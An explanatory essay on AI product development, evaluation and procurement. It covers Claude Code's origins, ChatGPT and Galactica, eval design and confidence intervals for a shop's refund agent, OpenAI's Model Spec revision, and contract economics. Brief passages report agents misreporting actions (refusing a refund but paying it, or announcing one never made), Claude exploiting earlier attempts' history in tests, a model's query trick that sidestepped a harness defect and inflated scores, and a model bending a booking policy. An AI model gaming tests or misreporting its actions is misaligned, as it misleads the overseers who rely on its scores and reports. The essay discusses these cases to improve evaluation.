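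The opposite risk is that the expected model arrives late or never. In April 2024, Humane began selling the AI Pin, a $699 wearable device meant to do by voice many of the things people did on a phone. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. In February 2025, Humane sold most of its assets to HP and shut down the service the pins depended on, so owners could not keep using them while they waited for better models. The device also overheated and had a weak battery, so better AI might not have saved it.

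Suppose a firm spends £200,000 preparing a product for an ability that models don't yet have, and being ready when the ability arrives would bring in £500,000. This bet is profitable on average only if the chance of the ability arriving in time is above 40%. A firm that believes the chance is 50% when it is really 25% will lose an average of £75,000 per bet.

Anthropic can estimate that chance better than most firms. Wu says her team met often with the company's researchers to discuss what the next models would be able to do. A start-up has only public announcements and its own tests, and cannot ask for a model to be trained on its problem. Abilities that a computer can check, such as coding, are also more likely to follow Mann's progression from 20% to 90% than judgement or office politics. The advice to "build for the model six months from now" is therefore riskier for a small firm selling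 management software than it was for Anthropic's coding team.

The same reasoning led Wu to say in 2026 that Claude Code has no long-term road map. *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles* (Hiller, 2026) reports her explanation that what is possible at the start of a project no longer predicts what will be possible at the end. The team has given up a long list of promised features, but it still plans. In 2025 she described its longer-term planning as asking what models would be good at in three months and building for that. Anthropic has also kept the same general direction for years, teaching its models first to code, then to use tools and then to operate computers.

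### ChatGPT and Galactica

The best-known case of early release is ChatGPT, which OpenAI put online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users. Developers could already pay to use closely related models, so the main things new to the public were a free chat window and a model trained to hold a conversation. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. John Schulman, who led much of the work, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular. OpenAI had a capability overhang and did not know how large it was.

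Meta had released a similar public text box two weeks earlier for Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and suggested using it to summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Users found that it produced convincing but false science, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

ChatGPT also made things up, so accuracy alone can't explain why the two launches went differently. Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, where invented facts are disqualifying, whereas people could enjoy ChatGPT's poems and jokes without trusting it on anything. Both companies learned about their models by releasing them early, but Meta had promised something its model could not do. ChatGPT was also better at conversation, and two launches aren't enough to show how much Meta's promise mattered.

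### An open text box or a narrow function?

In *Building AI products* (June 2024), the analyst Benedict Evans set out the main design choices. He started from a test in which he asked ChatGPT about applying for an Indian visa, a process he had just completed, and the answer was mostly wrong. Better models might solve this in time, but he argued that until then designers should assume the model will make mistakes. He also argued that a text box that accepts any question doesn't show users which questions are good ones.

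Evans described two alternatives. A company can limit a product to one field and surround the model with buttons and menus that show users what it can do. The advertising group WPP, for instance, built a dashboard that steers models towards a brand's tone or a particular audience. Or the company can hide the model completely, so users see only a feature that works. Evans compared language models to electric motors, which people buy inside drills and washing machines rather than separately.

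| Design | Example | What users have to know | What the maker can learn from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open text box | ChatGPT | What to ask, and when to doubt the answer | Uses that nobody had thought of |
| Narrow product | WPP's dashboard | Which of the tasks on offer they need | How well it does those tasks |
| Hidden function | Claude Code's automatic summaries of long conversations | Nothing about the model | Whether the feature around it works better |

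The last column matters for discovery. Customers can't use an invoice reader to recover wedding photographs, so its maker won't learn that they want to. An open text box reveals such requests, but it also exposes users to every weakness of the model. It therefore suits a team that is still looking for uses. Once the team has found one and has to make it dependable, a narrow design is more suitable. Stein's company, which could not tell a customer what its own agent would do with a comment in a document, had chosen the open design and accepted this drawback.

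Since 2024, Anthropic has mostly favoured open-ended products. Claude Code began in a single field, as Evans recommended, but its users applied it to others. Cowork made the agent easier to access without limiting it to particular tasks, and Latent Space notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had merged Cowork with its ordinary chat product. Evans had written that language models might prove general enough to leave little room for single-purpose tools, though he doubted that they could replace such tools yet.

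Narrow designs are still useful, however. Anthropic is a poor test of them because it sells a general model and benefits when people use it for everything. A shop that wants to process refunds doesn't need an agent that can also discuss unrelated topics, and it can check a refund form much more thoroughly than a text box. Open products also contain hidden functions. Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, uses a second model to judge whether an action is safe, and users mostly notice it only when it blocks something.

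### What would count as evidence?

Most of what outsiders know about this way of working comes from successful companies describing themselves, and their recollections are imprecise. In February 2026 Cherny told one interviewer that Claude Code had written about 10% of his code when it was released, and told another about 20%. He also recalled that by May 2025 it was writing perhaps 30% of his code. Yet in the 2025 interview with Latent Space, he and Wu had said that Claude Code had written about 80% of its own code. The figures may measure different things, since Cherny was not the only programmer, but they give very different impressions of how useful the early product was.

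Failures are harder to see than successes. Cherny says it is fine if 80% of ideas are bad, and the staff trials remove many of those before the public hears of them. Wolff (2026), in *Engineering at AI Speed*, argues that withdrawing features quickly is vital to the team's work, so some failures get past the trials. Companies that followed the same method and went bankrupt are also less likely to be interviewed about it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in encouraging this method, because it earns more when other firms experiment freely with its models.

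Better models could also explain Claude Code's success. Cherny himself links its growth to model releases in May and November 2025. If a new model would have made almost any sensible coding agent popular, the team's way of finding features deserves less credit.

It is also debatable how much of the method is technology-led. Latent demand is a need that customers have already shown, so building to meet it counts as customer-led development. Cherny's first terminal program fits the technology-led description well, but Cowork was a response to what customers were already doing. Users simply asked for some of Claude Code's features, including the ability to read web pages and a mode that copies the keyboard shortcuts of Vim, an old text editor. Cherny calls user feedback the team's single best signal. The method seems to start from the technology and become increasingly customer-led once people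 use the product.

To show that starting with a model works better than starting with customers' stated needs, researchers would have to compare the two methods. They could randomly assign teams to begin either by trying a model on many tasks or by interviewing customers, and give every team the same model, budget and deadline. A year later, they would calculate what share of all the products, including abandoned ones, still had paying users. If 10% of products succeeded under one method and 20% under the other, the study would need about 200 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A start-up accelerator might recruit that many over several years.

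A company like Anthropic could produce weaker evidence much sooner. It already measures how many people keep using each new feature. If it also recorded whether the idea came from a request, an observed workaround or an engineer's experiment, it could publish the success rate for each source. Teams may put more effort into their own ideas than into customers' requests, which would bias the comparison. Even so, if features that began as experiments lasted no longer than those customers requested, it would be hard to argue that AI products must start from the technology.

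## What do teams write down in place of a full specification?

A feature that began as an experiment has to become dependable once people rely on it, so the team needs a written standard. Many teams write down examples, as Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to developers, advises product managers to do in *Best Practices for AI Product Management*. A phrase like "a chatbot to answer banking inquiries" doesn't settle whether the chatbot should explain interest rates or help with a wire transfer. Ten to 50 sample conversations make that much clearer, and an engineer can use them to judge whether the product is feasible.

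Such examples become an eval when the team can run them repeatedly and score the AI product's behaviour against stated criteria. A team can build an eval around one product and one customer's rules, whereas a public benchmark compares models on a shared set of tasks.

### Testing one rule

Suppose the shop from the earlier sections wants its support agent to refuse refunds to customers without proof of purchase, Stein's example of a rule that should hold 100% of the time. The shop's figures below are invented, but the steps follow Anthropic's advice.

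The team starts by collecting real cases, in this example 50 old refund requests from the shop's inbox. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks enough at first, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. In 25 of the requests the customer had no proof: several had lost the receipt, one sent a receipt for a different item, and one claimed that a supervisor had already agreed. The 25 requests with proof matter just as much, because an agent that refused everybody would get full marks on the first group.

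Next, the team states what counts as a pass. The rule "Refuse without proof" leaves open whether a bank statement is proof. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so two of the shop's staff judge all 50 requests separately. They disagree about bank statements. They decide that a receipt or a valid order number counts as proof, and that a bank statement goes to a supervisor. The team also writes a correct response to each request to make sure that passing is possible.

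A grader then scores each attempt. It can be ordinary code, a person or another language model. Anthropic recommends code where it works, because it is cheap and consistent. Here, the code checks the payments database for a refund. This is safer than relying on the conversation, because an agent can politely refuse a refund and issue it anyway, or announce one that never happened. Code can't easily tell whether a refusal was clear and courteous, so a model grades that. People are the most trusted graders, but they are slow and expensive, so the team mostly uses them to check the model's grades.

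Model graders need checking because they can ignore their instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in pairs involving the model Gemma and 32.2% in pairs involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, although the researchers also reviewed them by hand.

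Even a grader that usually agrees with people can be biased. Suppose the model grader passes 90% of 400 replies for tone. Staff grade 50 of them and agree with it on 44. Of the other six, the grader passed five that staff failed and failed one that staff passed. It therefore passed a net four too many in 50, or 8 percentage points, so a better estimate of the pass rate is 82%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends corrections of this kind and warns against running statistical tests on a model grader's raw scores. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding peaked when graders and people agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but even the shop's 50 leave a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

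Graders written in code can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed grading faults like this one and used a less restrictive harness.

Because a model's output varies, the team runs each request several times. Each run starts clean so that the agent can't use information left over from earlier ones. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts. Consistency matters especially for the refund rule, because a refused customer can ask again. If the agent wrongly pays on 2% of attempts, and attempts are independent, a customer who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting the money.

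Finally, the team sets a threshold for each criterion. An occasional curt reply does little harm, so the shop might accept 90% for tone but insist on 100% for the refund rule.

### What does 45 out of 50 prove?

Suppose the agent passes on tone in 45 of 50 cases, which is exactly 90%. Its true success rate on requests of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that ranges calculated in this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of trials passed, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the two ends of the range are

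(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The range narrows slowly as the number of cases grows:

| Result | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent for small evals. The more familiar error bar, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), tends to be too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score, such as 50 passes out of 50, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail.

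A threshold of 45 out of 50 is therefore a poor way to tell a good agent from a slightly worse one. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would miss it 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% would reach it 22% of the time. Fifty cases are enough to notice that a change has halved the success rate, as early changes sometimes do, but far too few to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

### Why an absolute rule needs ordinary software

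If the team tests 300 refund requests that lack proof and the agent approves none of them, the test barely rules out a failure rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At a rate of 1%, the agent would grant about 1,000 wrongful refunds in 100,000 such conversations. To lower the plausible maximum to ten, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

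This calculation assumes 300 different requests. Running 25 requests twelve times each also gives 300 trials, but it covers only 25 situations. Suppose one trick, such as a forged note from a supervisor, appears in 4% of real requests and always works. A random set of 25 requests would miss it 36% of the time (0.96^25), and repeating those requests wouldn't help. A random set of 300 different requests would almost certainly include it. If customers share the trick online after launch, it will appear in more than 4% of requests.

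Tests cannot show that the failure rate is zero, so the shop should also use ordinary software to block unproven refunds. The agent may request a refund, but the payment program looks up the order itself and pays only if it finds one. If the agent has no other way to send money, it doesn't matter how persuasive the customer is. A bug in the program could still let an unproven refund through, but programmers can find and correct it.

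The payment program can enforce only what it can check. A person or a model has to read a photograph of a paper receipt, so the shop must either send such cases to staff or accept some risk. The program also can't stop the agent from promising a refund that the shop will not pay. The eval can still measure how often the agent makes such promises and how often it turns away people who have proof.

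### Criteria that change during grading

The shop may not know all its criteria until it has read some replies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* when they studied people using their tool, EvalGen. It suggests criteria, writes several graders for each, and picks the grader that best matches the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts. Nine practitioners who had built software with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Most worked on a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

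Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. Some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it."

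The study was small, with one short session per person and no comparison group. With more time, the participants might have settled their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were changing their criteria to fit the particular outputs, much as teachers revise a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students make. They conclude that people can't completely determine criteria before judging some outputs. A study of nine people doing one kind of task can't establish so general a claim, but it does show that experienced developers can be wrong about criteria they thought they had settled.

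Later researchers have built on the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from the outputs instead of asking users to state them first. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measures how people's standards shift between sessions by having them rate ideas in two waves and tracking changes in their ratings of a set of control ideas. If a developer tunes a system to people's criteria at one moment, the apparent improvement may therefore partly reflect a change in the raters' standards.

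Asking customers for criteria first is still worthwhile, but the supplier should treat the answers as a draft. Eight of Shankar's nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggestions reflected what they wanted, so people may recognise good criteria more easily than they can list them. One participant thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing. The shop could write its criteria, grade 20 replies and then revise them. It should keep the first version, because people can also lower their standards to suit what a model produces. Replacing "all" with "most" may have been sensible, but the shop can't judge such a change without a record of what it first wanted.

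The refund rule is less likely to change, because it comes from the shop's wish to avoid losing money rather than from reading replies. The definition of proof may well change when someone sends a kind of document the staff have never seen.

### When the model changes

Once an agent reliably passes a task, the team can keep that task as a regression test and rerun it after every change. The agent's score on these tests should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests something has broken. But a new model can pass every old test and still behave differently in ways nobody tested.

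OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, and the company suggests revisiting prompts that ask for concise answers (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). If the shop's prompt has always included "be concise" to restrain a wordy older model, the upgraded agent might refuse in one polite sentence and no longer explain how to find an order number. That reply would pass both the database check and the courtesy check, so the shop might first hear of the change from annoyed customers. Arawjo notes that model graders tend to favour longer answers, so the grader could also make the opposite mistake and mark down short replies that customers prefer.

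Tests can make an upgrade look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an engineer at Anthropic, Buleandra, who was about to report a substantial gain from a newer model. Buleandra read the transcripts first and found that the model had started using a LIMIT clause to cap the number of rows its database queries returned. This happened to avoid a defect in the test harness, and much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra repaired the harness.

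The code-review company Qodo had the opposite experience. It was unimpressed with Opus 4.5 at first because its short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. In another test, Opus 4.5 "failed" to book a flight as instructed because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the user better. Anthropic considers this a better solution, but an airline might disagree. A shop could have the same problem if a new model started finding loopholes in its refund policy.

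Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) claims that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. The claim is partly advertising, since it comes from the notice for an event about evals, but these cases show how a team could be unable to tell.

The grader may change as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in the system from a change in the model that grades it. The researchers simulated a change in the grader by replacing it with a smaller model, or by telling it to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. A team can detect such a change by regrading a fixed set of old replies from time to time. If their scores shift, the grader has changed. To find changes that no test covers, the team can also send a few hundred recent requests to both the old and the new model and read the pairs of replies that differ most.

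### OpenAI's move from rules towards judgement

AI companies have a larger version of the shop's problem, because they can't list everything people will ask a general-purpose model. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included default guidance on formatting and a section on keeping the conversational style warm, empathetic and helpful.

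On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made these changes because models need to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover.

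Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI kept most of its rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The shop similarly has a fixed barrier on payments and allows more discretion over tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are unchanged, and the Spec still consists of rules about actions, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character. The revision therefore moves modestly towards relying on judgement, most visibly in matters of style.

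Relying on a model's judgement also has risks, as OpenAI acknowledges in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Following instructions only literally makes a model least useful in cases that nobody fully anticipated, but if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, it replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide.

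Principles are also harder to test than detailed rules. Code can count bullet points, but a person or a model has to judge whether a reply suited the reader. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Evals can have the same weakness. A team that keeps only the cases on which two experts already agree will fill its eval with easy ones. It has to argue about the hard cases, as the shop's staff did with bank statements, and add them once it reaches a decision. Writing down a principle also doesn't make a model follow it, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

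### Failures that nobody thought to test

An eval covers only what someone thought to include. The shop's 50 refund requests wouldn't show how the agent responds to a customer who has been burnt by a faulty kettle and asks what to do.

Anthropic replies that evals are one layer of protection among several, and that teams should also monitor the live product, look into complaints and read a sample of conversations every week. Conversations revealed new uses to Claude Code's team, and they can reveal new failures too. A team can turn each failure into a test case, so the eval gradually comes to include problems nobody foresaw.

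How quickly this works depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a supplier handles 10,000 conversations a week and reads 100 chosen at random. A failure that affects 2% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing in the first week's sample, but one that affects 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. On average, the supplier would have to read 1,000 conversations to find the rarer failure, which would take ten weeks, and by then it would have affected about 100 customers. That is too late for harm the shop can't undo, so the shop needs limits in ordinary software from the start.

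The supplier can find some failures sooner by having software pick out conversations that mention injuries or lawyers, or in which a customer repeats an earlier question. But somebody has to think of those signs in advance, so part of the sample should remain random. The people reading the sample must also know enough to recognise a failure, because a confident reply that misstates the returns policy looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

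Live samples also leave out requests that people have stopped making. If the agent gives useless answers about warranties in March, customers may have stopped asking by April, and the conversations the team reads in May will contain no sign of the problem.

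## How do organisations decide what to buy, and on what terms?

A shop can read live conversations only once it has a system running, usually after it has signed a contract. So it has to choose a supplier and agree a price on weaker evidence. Economists have studied this kind of purchase since 1970, mostly for simpler products.

### Buying what nobody can inspect

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) introduced the idea of an experience good, which a buyer has to use before judging its quality. A customer can check the colour of a coat in the shop, but has to open a tin of tuna to find out how it tastes. This hardly matters for cheap products, because buyers can try one and switch brands if they dislike it.

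Nelson's buyers should start with a small purchase and repeat it if they are satisfied. This works for tinned food because one tin tastes much like the next. But a month of good answers from an AI agent about parcels may reveal little about how well it will answer questions about refunds, so the agent is more like a separate experience good for each kind of task. Its buyer has to run a new trial for each kind of work, and perhaps again when the supplier replaces the model.

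Used cars are experience goods too, as Subwiki's *Adverse selection in experience goods* points out, but a car's owner already knows its quality from using it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can destroy a market. In its main example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any lower price, the best remaining cars leave the market and buyers again value the rest at less than the price, so no cars are sold. Economists call this process adverse selection.

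The collapse depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof notes that trade survives if both sides have the same estimates of each car's quality, even uncertain ones. If a supplier is as unsure as the shop about whether its agent can handle the shop's refunds, they can agree a price that reflects the odds. The shop may still be disappointed, but uncertainty does less damage to a market when both sides share it.

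The supplier and the buyer each know something the other doesn't. A supplier with a hundred similar customers knows roughly how often its agent fails for them, while a shop buying the agent knows how muddled its own customers' requests are.

A contract could settle all this if it covered everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the economist Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, explains what happens when it can't, using the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, so the contract doesn't fully define purity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine, and the contract allows it. Because the plant has no other supplier nearby, the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal. Economists call this hold-up. The owner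 of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which Hart calls the residual control right.

The supplier of an AI product usually decides which model runs it. The shop becomes more dependent on the supplier as it connects its order system to the agent and trains its staff to work with it. A chief information officer quoted in MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) said that once a firm has trained a system on its own processes, "the switching costs become prohibitive."

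Hart's power plant could protect itself by building midway between several mines, just as a shop could choose software that works with several companies' models. The plant could also buy the mine. The nearest equivalent for the shop is to run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and decide when to change it. But Hart points out that a mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to think of improvements, and a shop that runs its own agent would also have to improve it without a supplier's help.

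### Demonstrations, referrals and unofficial use

MIT NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, interviewed people at 52 organisations about how they choose AI products. One chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations in a year and considered only one or two of the products useful. The way salespeople select tasks to demonstrate could alone explain this. If an agent succeeds at half of all tasks, a salesperson can rehearse ten, show the five that worked, and give a flawless demonstration.

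Buyers told MIT NANDA that they relied heavily on recommendations from people they knew. A recommendation from a firm with similar work is useful evidence, but ten recommendations may be much weaker evidence than they seem if nine of the firms bought the product because the tenth did. The more successful buyers judged products by results in their own operations and gave little weight to public model scores.

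Staff may already know more than the purchasing department about what AI is useful for. MIT NANDA found that employees at over 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. One firm spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but its lawyer kept drafting in ChatGPT because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. Some of the strongest purchases began with employees like her, who had found uses for AI on their own and then argued for an official version.

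US government data show a much smaller gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that workers used AI in 23% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. It also found that some workers used AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. Unofficial use helps identify promising tasks, but staff estimates of time saved need checking, given how badly developers judged theirs.

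A pilot (a limited trial on the buyer's own work) is better evidence because the supplier doesn't choose the tasks. Intercom, a customer-service software company, offers a 14-day free trial of its AI agent, Fin. In 14 days the shop would receive about 560 refund requests, enough to estimate the success rate to within about four percentage points. But such a short trial can easily miss rare failures, and a trial in October wouldn't include the returns that follow Christmas.

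### Did 95% of organisations get nothing?

The best-known figure about such pilots is the same MIT NANDA report's claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), the evidence was interviews with 150 executives, a survey of 350 employees and a review of 300 AI projects.

The report's numbers do not support the headline. It says that 60% of organisations evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put one into production. If these are all percentages of the same organisations, 5 of every 20 that ran a pilot succeeded, or 25%. The other 80% of all organisations never ran one. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) compares counting them as failures to counting people without cars as failed drivers, and complains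 that the report never explains which group each percentage refers to.

The definition of success is also demanding, because users or executives had to say that the tool had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, points out that a tool that falls short of this can still bring some return. The 5% also excludes general tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed.

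Another widely repeated finding is that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. If these are success rates, they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, because any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%. They may instead be each method's share of deployments, since they add up to 100% and appear in a chart labelled "% of Deployments". MIT NANDA also warns that firms that buy from partners may differ from those that build their own tools.

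Both sides have a stake in this dispute. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommends agents that remember and learn, naming NANDA's own framework. Fortune saw no sign that this had skewed the results. Raynovich's firm sells research on business uses of AI and counters with more than 130 case studies, which Raynovich admits are mostly successes. The interviews are useful evidence about why buyers are unhappy, but a shop cannot use the 95% figure to estimate how likely its own pilot is to fail.

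### Adoption is easier to count than returns

Official statistics show how much figures like the 95% claim depend on who answers, although they don't test that claim. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) claims that 88% of its respondents' organisations used it.

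Much of the difference probably comes from firm size. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises its rate from 18% to 32%, and among very large firms in information, finance and professional services it is 50% to 60%. In surveys of individuals, about 41% say they use generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Survey wording also affects the figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so earlier rates aren't comparable.

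Figures on abandoned projects come mostly from companies that sell research or advice. Fortune cites a claim by S&P Global that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned. The figure probably comes from a survey of 1,006 respondents that S&P Global (2025) dates to October and November 2024, before most of today's agents existed. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) claims that 31% of the uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share of a year earlier, but that only one initiative in four was bringing the growth its owners expected. A pilot that costs little and shows that a system doesn't work saves the firm from a larger purchase, so an abandoned pilot isn't necessarily a mistake.

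The best official evidence on returns is a correlation in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which found that firms that used AI more widely also performed better commercially. AI may have helped them, or successful firms may have more money to spend on it. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, so for most firms any gains so far have not come from a smaller payroll.

### Two purchases

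A large American software company bought an AI tool that suggested replies for its customer-support staff to use or ignore. The company gave the tool to different staff at different times, which let the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measure its effect. Their paper, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), reports that access to the tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average across 5,172 workers. Less experienced staff gained most, while the quality of the best workers' answers fell slightly. Resolving more issues per hour doesn't necessarily raise profit, but few AI purchases have such good evidence behind them. Any large buyer can introduce a tool in stages and make the same comparison.

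McDonald's had less success with automated order-taking, which it tested with IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs. In 2021 its chief executive said that an early version at ten Chicago restaurants got about 85% of orders right and needed staff to help with about a fifth of them. McDonald's ended the test in the summer of 2024, and CNBC reported that the system had struggled with accents and dialects. The technology was older than today's models, so its accuracy is little guide to theirs. McDonald's could easily specify what it wanted, since a correct order is what the driver asked for, but it couldn't know beforehand whether the system would get enough orders right. The test let the company find out without installing the system in its thousands of other restaurants.

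### Who bears the risk?

A contract can move part of this uncertainty from the buyer to the supplier. The usual arrangements differ in how much they move.

| Arrangement | What the buyer still risks | What the supplier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subscription | Paying for a system that settles few cases | Losing the renewal |
| Paid pilot | The pilot fee and staff time | Doing the setting-up work and selling nothing more |
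| Payment per resolved case | Staff costs for the failures, and a large bill if volume rises | Running attempts that earn nothing |
| Supplier's engineers inside the customer | Depending on people who will leave | Their salaries, if the price doesn't cover them |
| Short contract | The cost of switching | Losing the customer before recovering the cost of setting up |
| Warranty | Losses that the wording or a cap excludes | Refunds or damages |
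| Exit right when the model changes | The cost of finding a replacement | Losing the customer after an upgrade |

A paid pilot is worth its fee when it can change the buyer's decision. Suppose a one-year contract costs £50,000, and the system has a 50% chance of working, in which case it would save the buyer £100,000. A buyer who signs without a pilot gains nothing on average. If a £10,000 pilot reliably shows whether the system works, the buyer signs only if it does and gains £15,000 on average, after paying for the pilot. The fee also gives the supplier a reason to take the pilot seriously, although a supplier confident of winning the contract may offer it free.

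Some suppliers also send engineers to work inside the customer's organisation. The data-analysis company Palantir made this practice well known and calls them forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic now hire people for similar jobs. The arrangement suits what von Hippel calls sticky information, because an engineer who sits beside the refunds team will notice things that nobody would have put in a specification. The supplier bears the risk of the job taking longer than expected if it charges a fixed price, while the customer bears that risk if the supplier charges by the day. Either way, the engineers' salaries restrict the practice to large contracts, and the people who understand the customer's system best may end up being the supplier's employees.

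Guarantees such as warranties put the risk on the seller, as Akerlof notes. They can also signal quality, since a seller who knows a product is bad will hesitate to guarantee it. That signal is weaker for AI, because an honest supplier may refuse to guarantee a success rate it can't predict. The supplier can more safely guarantee behaviour that ordinary software enforces, such as never paying a refund without a valid order. Software contracts also commonly cap damages at roughly the fees paid, which may be far less than the harm a bad AI agent could do.

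### A fixed fee or payment per case?

Intercom charges for Fin by results. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a firm that uses Fin with another company's help-desk software pays $49 a month, which covers 50 resolved conversations, and $0.99 for each one after that. Suppose the shop, which gets 1,200 refund requests a month, compares this with an invented rival that charges a flat $600 a month. Staff handle the requests the agent can't resolve, at $3 each.

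| Monthly result | Agent resolves 30% | Agent resolves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 360 | 840 |
| Flat fee | $600 | $600 |
| Flat fee per resolved request | $1.67 | $0.71 |
| Payment by results | $356 | $831 |
| Staff cost for the other requests | $2,520 | $1,080 |
| Total with the flat fee | $3,120 | $1,680 |
| Total with payment by results | $2,876 | $1,911 |

The flat fee is cheaper if the agent resolves more than about 51% of requests. If the shop considers the two success rates equally likely, the average payments are $600 and $594, so its choice is mainly about risk. Payment by results narrows the gap between the good and bad totals from $1,440 to $965. About two thirds of the shop's risk remains because it still has to pay staff to handle the requests the agent fails to resolve.

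The supplier takes on the rest of the risk. If each attempt costs it $0.30 to run, it spends $360 a month. Payment by results would then lose it $4 a month at the lower success rate and earn it $471 at the higher one, while a flat fee would earn it $240 at either rate.

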